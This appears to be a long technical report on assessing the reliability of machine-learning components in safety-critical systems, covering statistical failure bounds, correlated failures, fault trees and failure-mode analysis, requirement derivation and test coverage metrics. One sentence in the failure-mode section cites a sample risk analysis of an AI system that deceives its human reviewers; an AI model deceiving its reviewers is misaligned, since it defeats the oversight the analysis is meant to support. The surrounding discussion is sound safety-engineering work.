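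Road driving is a milder case. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this figure in 2016, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It comes from dividing 3 by the United States fatality rate in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in under two years, but the public would be sharing the road with the cars throughout the test.

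### Redundant versions fail together

When one program cannot be shown to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, a system that combines three versions of it might be. Separate teams write the versions, and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

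Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason versions fail together is that different teams make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini stress, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and two versions each fail independently on a random half of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.01% of them. In fact both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of the total, which is 50 times as many. There is no obvious reason why two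 image models would be different, since a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both.

Testers also cannot establish whether the versions fail independently by looking for joint failures. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. An engineer who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the actual rate is about 10⁻⁷.

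Littlewood describes a more promising arrangement, in which a complex primary system has a backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the primary fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands, and engineers put the probability that the backup has any fault at 10⁻². If they pessimistically assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the primary does, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two numbers still requires an independence assumption, but a weaker one, that the presence of a fault in the backup is unrelated to how often the primary fails. A trained model could be the primary in such a pair, but it is hardly simple enough to be the backup.

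### What prior belief buys

Bayesian methods let an assessor use evidence besides the test results. The assessor describes their belief about p with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then uses the test results to update the prior into a posterior.

The usual prior is a Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the parameters act like counts of failures and successes. Beta(1, 1) treats every value of p as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that p exceeds x after n failure-free tests is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the expression behind the rule of three with n + 1 tests instead of n.

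A stronger prior reduces the number of tests needed. With a Beta(1, 20,000) prior, the assessor needs only about 10,000 failure-free tests to be 95% sure that p is below 10⁻⁴, because the prior has the same effect as 20,000 failure-free tests that nobody ran. Whether this prior is reasonable depends entirely on how the assessor arrived at the 20,000.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies an equivalent calculation to a trained model that detects cones. The model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a posterior mean of 4.4% for the miss rate, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The method then widens the distribution, by an amount that is a matter of judgement, to allow for doubts about the quality of the dataset. This is necessary because the width of a Beta posterior depends on the number of tests and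 the share of failures, and the posterior would be just as narrow if the images were badly chosen.

Few assessors can justify a full prior distribution for the failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

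When the test shows no failures, this least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the stated confidence θ on a rate of exactly ε, so that a good system is only as good as the belief requires. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed bound p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. They set ε at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the 275 million that the classical method requires.

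The same formula gives 273 million miles for a prior confidence of 50%, and none for 95%. Being 95% rather than 90% sure beforehand therefore reduces the required driving by 69 million miles, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish between those two levels of confidence. The belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than people is also a strong one. By the rule of three, it would take 27.5 billion fatality-free miles to show this by driving.

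To justify a prior belief in the car's safety, Zhao and colleagues point to simulation and, above all, to safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has yet found a way to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. In a follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues similarly say that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing.

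A fatality during the test greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile after one death, the 90% assessor needs 3.88 billion miles. The paper lists 243 million miles as the classical answer, but that is only one death divided by the claimed rate. The 95% bound in the table above, 4.74/n, requires 1.15 billion miles.

The conservative figure is so high because of a second belief, that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵. After a death, the least favourable prior places the good cars at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is very strong evidence that the car is a bad one. An assessor might choose this floor as a formality, but raising it to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to 2.2 billion miles.

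### Conditions for a trained model

These bounds apply to a trained model as well as to any other system if their assumptions hold, but the assumptions are easier to break with trained models. The examples below each break one assumption for a pedestrian detector that has passed 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the assumptions held, that record would bound its failure rate at 10⁻⁴ per encounter with 95% confidence.

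**The test inputs must follow the operational profile.** Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 test encounters were at night, but half of all encounters in use will be. If all the detector's failures are at night, the test rules out only night failure probabilities above 3/3,000, or 10⁻³. The overall bound is then half of that, 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is five times weaker than before. In general, each kind of input has a ratio of its share in use to its share in the test, and the bound grows by the largest of these ratios. For a kind missing from the test, the ratio is infinite.

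**The tests must be independent.** *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability r. If r is greater than p, failures cluster. The paper's formula implies that n failure-free tests then provide only about as much evidence as n(1 − r) independent ones. With r = 0.9, which is plausible for consecutive video frames, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to 3,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to 10⁻³.

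Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. If the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and allows any chance that failures cluster, a growing run of successes first raises the conservative confidence in the claim and eventually lowers it. Confidence falls because the least favourable prior includes a system whose tests all pass or all fail together. A very long run of successes is unlikely even for a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands, but likely for the all-or-nothing system.

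That system is an extreme case, and the result is not a reason to stop testing early. But when a system passes more tests than expected, testers should check whether the tests were too easy or the oracle missed failures.

**The labels must be more accurate than the claim.** If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, and the bound for 30 failures is 1.4 × 10⁻³. This error is easy to correct by checking the 30 disagreements by hand. Mistakes that the annotators share with the detector are harder to correct because they produce no disagreements to check. If the annotators overlook half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, perhaps because both have trouble with dark coats, the test exposes only half the failures, and the bound for a test with no observed failures doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

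Sometimes testers cannot observe whether a system's decision was correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can overrule a car's planned action. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so the decision has to be labelled right or wrong by simulating what the car would otherwise have done. Their calculations leave out uncertainty about such labels, but they show that a log of failures that doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

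**Developers must not tune the model on the test set.** Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and keep any that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, rather than the intended 5%. Dividing α by 20 corrects for this but raises the number of tests to about 60,000.

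That correction works only if the developers chose all 20 versions before testing. If they look at the failures, retrain on them and test again, no simple correction applies. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the 30,000 answers passes every time, however likely it is to fail on new inputs.

### After a model update

The last condition is that the model does not change after testing. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after a fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. If a detector passed 30,000 encounters, was retrained and has since passed 3,000, its bound would be 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁴.

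Even minor retraining can make a model much less reliable, and a small chance of this is enough to undermine a strong claim about its failure rate. If the old detector failed on 10⁻⁴ of encounters, and there is a 1% chance that retraining raised this to 1%, the expected failure probability roughly doubles. Retraining can also change a model's answers on any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

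A record of steady improvement does not help much in showing that a system is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 takeovers by human drivers of Waymo's self-driving cars over 51 months. The best model predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on them for safety, because the latest change to the system may have broken the trend, and the model would not reflect that until the next failure.

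*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to keep some of the old evidence when a system's situation changes. It extends conservative Bayesian inference by adding a belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In the paper's example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous per scenario, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

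Winter driving provides little evidence about safety in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the figure of 120 is best taken as an illustration.

The example also keeps the car's software fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that raise the problem, but leave changes to the system itself for future work. The mathematics could probably apply to such changes too, but justifying the 90% would be harder. Weather records can support a belief that summer is milder than winter, but the obvious way to show that a retrained model is no worse than its predecessor is to test it again.

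Developers can at least limit exposure while they collect that evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys its cars in stages and uses the safe operation of each stage to support a longer prediction for the next. An updated model could also start again with a small fleet, though its passengers would be part of the test.

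## From hazard analysis to a requirement on the model

A test can bound a model's failure rate, but someone has to decide beforehand what rate is low enough. Engineers get such limits from hazard analysis, in which they identify the harm a system could do and work out how much each part can be allowed to contribute. The usual methods are fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis and, for cars, a rating of severity, exposure and controllability.

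### Fault trees

A fault tree has a failure of the whole system at the top and, below it, the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it on a missile launch control system. The branches meet at gates. The output of an AND gate fails only if everything below it fails, and the output of an OR gate fails if anything below it does. For two events A and B:

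- AND: Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A), which equals Pr(A) × Pr(B) if the events are independent
- OR: Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B), which is close to the plain sum if both events are rare

Jahanian's example is a shutdown system with two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves, either of which can contain it. Each valve develops faults at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a yearly test reveals them. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so each valve is out of action about 0.66% of the time. The probability that both are out of action at once is 0.0066², or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is 95% of the whole system's failure probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so better sensors would barely reduce it.

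This result depends heavily on the valves failing independently. If the same corrosive fluid ran through both, and one valve had a 10% chance of being faulty whenever the other was, the system's failure probability would be about 15 times higher.

The inputs to this calculation and the independence assumption are both harder to justify for a trained model. A valve's failure probability comes from its failure rate and test interval, while a model's failure probability changes with the operational profile. The conditions that cause a model's errors also tend to occur together.

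*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that has two redundant sensors, each with its own recognition software. Small or partly hidden objects cause errors in one, and dense traffic and distant objects cause errors in the other. Dense traffic also hides objects, so it can impair both sensors at once, but a fault tree treats the four conditions as independent.

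Gansch and colleagues compare the fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which conditions can influence one another. According to the tree, the system would never miss an object if traffic were never dense, but in the network the system's miss rate would fall only by a factor of 3.6. Of the four conditions, hidden objects have the third-largest effect on the miss rate in the tree and the largest in the network. The numbers do not come from a real car, so the comparison shows how a fault tree can mislead an engineer but not how large the error would be in practice.

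### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis works upwards from the parts of a system. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. They score every failure mode for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, as *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) explains.

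Suppose a team scores a missed pedestrian 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection. Multiplying these gives 180. The team scores needless hard braking 6, 7 and 5, which gives 210 and ranks it above the missed pedestrian. If the team raises the occurrence score for a missed pedestrian from 2 to 3, its product becomes 270 and the order reverses.

These products look more exact than they are. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, describes the scores as ordinal quantities that experts assign, so a score of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The report's lowest occurrence score stands for a frequency of 0.01%, so a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would get the same score as one with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

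Severity scores still apply when a system uses a trained model, because they rate the harm the whole system causes. Hitting a pedestrian is just as bad whether the camera broke or the model misread a good image.

Occurrence scores are usually based on the failure record of similar parts, but AI lacks such a record. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) contrasts this lack with the well-catalogued failures of mechanical systems. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the same ten-point likelihood scale in its study of safety methods for machine learning, but choosing a score on that scale still requires evidence. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a sample analysis of an AI system that deceives its human reviewers rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero",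 which is not a number that can be used to calculate a risk score.

Detection is also harder to score, because a detector that misses a pedestrian usually gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The list of failure modes is still worth making. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI and tabulate causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode, but do not assign occurrence scores. They use incident reports only to classify causes, because calculating an incident rate would also require a record of how much the systems were used.

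The National Academies committee suggests creating public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk tolerable over a range of scenario probabilities, which could replace a single guess at occurrence. For example, a detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If between 10% and 60% of encounters could happen at night, developers would use the worst case of 60%, which gives an overall miss rate of 0.64%.

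### Severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry's standard for electronic malfunctions, ISO 26262, uses different ratings. Engineers rate the severity of a possible injury from S0 to S3 and exposure to the driving situation in which it could happen from E0 to E4. They also rate controllability, which is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, from C0 to C3. If no rating is zero, they can find the required safety level by adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

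Failing to brake for a pedestrian in a city would typically rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. Engineers can then put this hazard at the top of a fault tree to find which failures could cause it, as *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) does.

None of these ratings depends on how often a component fails, so a team can assign them before training a model. Severity and exposure carry over unchanged, but controllability often gets worse because a driverless car has no driver to take over.

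Level D sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures and strict rules for developing software. Neither limits the share of pedestrians that a detector may miss.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai derives such a limit for a system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A camera feeds images to a neural network, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The crew should see the signs anyway, so a failed alert is classified as minor and has a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

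1. A fault tree for the alert allows missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The system has 12 images in which to find a sign. This number depends on the taxiing speed, the braking, the crew's reaction time and the distance at which detection has to begin.
3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
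4. If each image is missed with probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses has a binomial distribution:

Probability of failure = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

5. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet an objective of two failures in 10,000 operations, because it has twelve chances to detect the sign and the system needs only six detections.

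The limit depends on how many detections are required. It would be about 0.177 with five and about 0.087 with seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for future work and accepts that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai also calculates how many images a test needs, using Hoeffding's inequality. This limits the probability δ that an average measured on η independent samples differs from the true average by more than ε:

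δ ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²), so it is enough to have η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The gap between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124 is 0.024. Pai sets ε to half of that, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of ln(2000) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images. This figure is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors between 0 and 1. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images for a true miss rate of 0.1.

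### When one miss makes the next more likely

The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely, but Pai's figures make that doubtful. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop if the crew reacts in three seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Detection has to begin by 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. If the twelve images have to fit into that time, they will be nearly as alike as consecutive video frames, and misses will tend to occur in consecutive images.

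A beta-binomial model allows for this. Each approach to a sign gets its own miss probability, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and the twelve images are independent only once that probability is fixed. The probability of k misses is then

C(12, k) × B(k + a, 12 − k + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The average miss probability is a/(a + b), and the correlation between misses in any two images is 1/(a + b + 1). An average of 0.1 with a correlation of 0.1 therefore means a = 0.9 and b = 8.1.

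Pai calculates only the independent case. The other rows below are new arithmetic on the same example.

| Correlation between images | Failure probability if p = 0.1 | Compared with the objective | Largest p that meets the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter | 0.124 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | nine tenths | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times | 0.0002 |

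The margin between 0.124 and 0.1 allows for a correlation of only about 0.01. A correlation of 0.1 would put the system about forty times over its objective, and the network would then have to miss less than 1% of images to meet that objective.

Ordinary changes in weather could easily produce a correlation that large. Suppose 80% of approaches are in clear weather, where the network misses 5% of images, and 20% are in rain, where it misses 30%. It still misses 10% overall, and the correlation is 0.11. The system almost never fails in clear weather, but it fails on 3.9% of approaches in rain, so it fails on 0.8% of all approaches.

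Pai replies that the binomial model only sets the requirements, and that developers have to verify the finished system on realistic, correlated images. This is a reasonable defence, because his requirements include the original objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and a detector whose misses come in long runs would fail when tested against it.

But Pai also claims that the derived requirements are "the minimum required, being the tolerable worst-case". He argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistently wrong behaviour, and that any system verified to meet the requirements will also meet the objective. This is wrong for the requirement on single images. That requirement assumes random errors, which are less harmful than consistent ones, so it does not cover the worst case. A network that misses every image on 10% of approaches, and none on the rest, has the permitted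 miss rate of 0.1, yet the system fails 500 times as often as the objective allows.

Developers can still use the figure of 0.124 to reject a network, but not to accept one. If some approaches are harder than others and the misses are otherwise independent, failure can only be more likely than it would be with the same average miss rate on every approach, because at these low rates the extra failures on hard approaches outnumber those avoided on easy ones. Independence is then the best case, so a network that misses more than 12.4% of images cannot meet the objective. A network that missed exactly every second image would be an exception, since the system would always get its six detections, but near-identical images are unlikely to produce that pattern.

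To accept one, they have to test whole approaches. By the rule of three, about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would support the objective with 95% confidence, and 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500. That is not much more work than Pai's image test, because Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples. If that means using one image per approach, the 26,393 images would have to come from as many approaches. Testing whole approaches also needs no assumption about how the images within each one are related. It is practical here only because the objective for a minor failure is so lenient.

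### Two models that fail together

Twelve images from one camera provide weak redundancy, because the same model processes nearly the same input each time. A second sensor with its own model should do better, but as with separately written programs, an engineer cannot assume that the two fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the radar misses 20% of those the camera misses, then both sensors miss the same 0.2% of pedestrians, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

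An engineer needs that 20% figure for the AND gate. Joint failures are usually too rare to measure in conventional software, but trained models fail often enough for testers to count them. In 30,000 encounters the camera would miss about 300 pedestrians, and testers could check how many of those the radar also missed. The result would hold only for the operational profile they tested, since fog, for example, might affect the camera much more than the radar.

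Models trained on similar data can fail together for several reasons. If two teams use the same public collection of driving scenes and it contains no snow, both of their detectors may fail in snow. Both can also learn the same annotators' mistakes, or start from the same pretrained network. The National Academies committee warns that the safeguards routinely added to safety systems to make up for weak components may not fully compensate for a model's degradation.

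Some of the largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, because public leaderboards record their answers to the same thousands of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

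| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. Buying the two best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

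These percentages can't go straight into a fault tree. They describe what happens once both models have failed, whereas the AND gate needs the probability that the second model fails when the first does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two. Among the questions that at least one model gets wrong, it is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 10 questions wrong, 6 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to 3 of those 6. At least one model is wrong on 14 questions, so the measure is 3/14, or 21%.

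Identical wrong answers are especially harmful when a system takes a vote among its models. If the models give different wrong answers, the system can detect the disagreement and stop, but a shared wrong answer can win the vote. A yes/no detector has only one possible wrong answer for each input, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote among models can add little. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had been wrong independently half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%.

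*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer, both with high confidence. The study used only 46 questions, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant, so it adds little to the larger studies.

Shared errors also affect testing. Developers sometimes use one language model to judge another's answers, because human labels are expensive. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Two detectors would have the same problem if developers used one to label the other's test images.

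These percentages show that a different supplier is poor evidence of independence, though they don't apply directly to a camera and a radar, which differ far more than two language models do. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of independence, and report that AI agents built on the same model often fail together. Without a measured rate of joint failure, an engineer can safely claim only that the pair fails no more often than its better member. For the camera and radar above, that limit is a miss rate of 1%, the same as for either sensor alone.

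## How much of the operating conditions the data cover

Miss rates like those of the camera and the radar hold only for conditions like the ones in the test. Suppose two companies each test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, and each detector makes 200 errors, for an accuracy of 98%. Company A used 8,000 daytime images, on which its detector made 80 errors, and 2,000 night images, on which it made 120. Company B used only daytime images. Detector A's error rate is 1% by day and 6% at night, so in a taxi that does half its driving at night, it would err on about 3.5% of images. Detector B's error rate is 2% by day, but its test had no night images, so in the same taxi it could err on anywhere from 1% to 51% of images, and testing it on a million more daytime images would barely narrow that range.

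Condition coverage is how much of the operational design domain the data represent. A larger test set narrows the confidence bound for the conditions it contains, and accuracy is an average over those conditions, so neither reveals that a condition is missing. (In conventional software testing the same term concerns the true-or-false conditions in a program. Set coverage, the share of cases in which a prediction set contains the true answer, is also unrelated.)

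If the training data leave out some operating conditions, the system is more likely to make errors in those conditions, and test data with the same gap won't reveal them. The two often share gaps because developers commonly collect one body of data and split it at random. For example, if that data includes no photographs taken at night, the system will be neither trained nor tested on them.

### Why executing every line shows almost nothing

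Developers of conventional software measure test coverage over the program's code rather than its inputs. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that at least one test executes. If no test runs the branch that handles a frozen speed sensor, the tests won't reveal a mistake in that branch.

A program that applies a neural network has few branches that depend on its input. Whatever the image shows, the program multiplies the input by the learned weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and repeats this layer by layer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. A test that uses only daytime images can therefore run every line without checking what the model has learned about pedestrians at night, which is stored in the weights.

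Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it outputs a number for each input. With a threshold t,

Neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons).

A single input executed all of a network's code but activated fewer than 10% of its neurons. Pei and colleagues illustrate what random tests miss with a network that tells faces from cars. Few photographs strongly activate both a neuron for noses and a neuron for the colour red, so testers may never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car.

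DeepXplore, a testing tool, alters an image step by step to activate more neurons and to make several similar models disagree. A disagreement suggests that one of the models is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. One driving model steered left on a photograph but right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 models, and retraining on the altered images improved accuracy by up to 3%. However, it cannot find errors that all the models share. Its results also don't show that activating more neurons helped, since a search for disagreement would find errors anyway.

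### What happened when researchers checked neuron coverage

High neuron coverage can be easy to achieve, so it doesn't show that testing was thorough. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports finding further errors after that point. Coverage also depends on the activation threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

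Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of the early checks. They took two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image slightly until a model gets it wrong, and modified them so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. This gave them 2,095 test suites for eight models. They measured how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of each suite, across 64 combinations of settings.

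| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Outputs spread evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They conclude that increasing neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection. The counts support a weaker claim, since 33 of 64 is about half, roughly what one would expect if coverage and defects were unrelated. There is better evidence that higher coverage goes with less realistic images.

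An experiment on handwritten digits shows that a test suite's coverage can rise without the tests becoming more thorough. The researchers started with 30 images of each digit and altered them until neuron coverage had risen by about 40%. The model then classified 45% of the images as 8s, since an 8 tends to activate more neurons than the other digits.

Complete neuron coverage can also leave combinations of features untested. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both activates both neurons, so coverage is complete even though nobody has tested a vehicle without a stop sign or a stop sign without a vehicle.

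Other studies reach similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes at finding faults probably came from searching for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) rather than from high coverage.

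Researchers have since proposed many variants. One, defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and measures how many sections the tests reach. Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead measured how widely the neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together, which requires no thresholds or sections. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower this kind of coverage. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the original two tests.

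Yuan and colleagues had responded to this problem by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the pair with outputs of ±10 comes first and 62.5 if it comes last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a set of ImageNet photographs 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

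Kim and colleagues point out that research on neural-network coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and has hardly considered ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. The experiments therefore give good reason not to maximise neuron coverage, but they provide little evidence about whether a low value would have warned company B that it had no night images, which the company could have found out more easily by counting.

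### Counting combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage starts from a list of conditions and the values each can take. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of all valid t-way combinations that occur in the data, where t is the number of conditions considered together. "Valid" excludes impossible combinations, such as snow falling in a tunnel.

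Consider operating conditions that vary by weather (clear, rain, snow), light (day, night) and road (motorway, city, rural). Suppose the data contain clear days on motorways and in cities, clear nights in cities, rainy days on motorways, rainy nights in cities and snowy days on rural roads.

| Conditions considered together | Possible combinations | In the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 100% |
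| Two | 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Three | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 6 | 33% |

The data include every condition individually, but they contain no snow at night, no snow in cities and no motorways at night. A developer who checks each condition separately, rather than in pairs, will miss these gaps.

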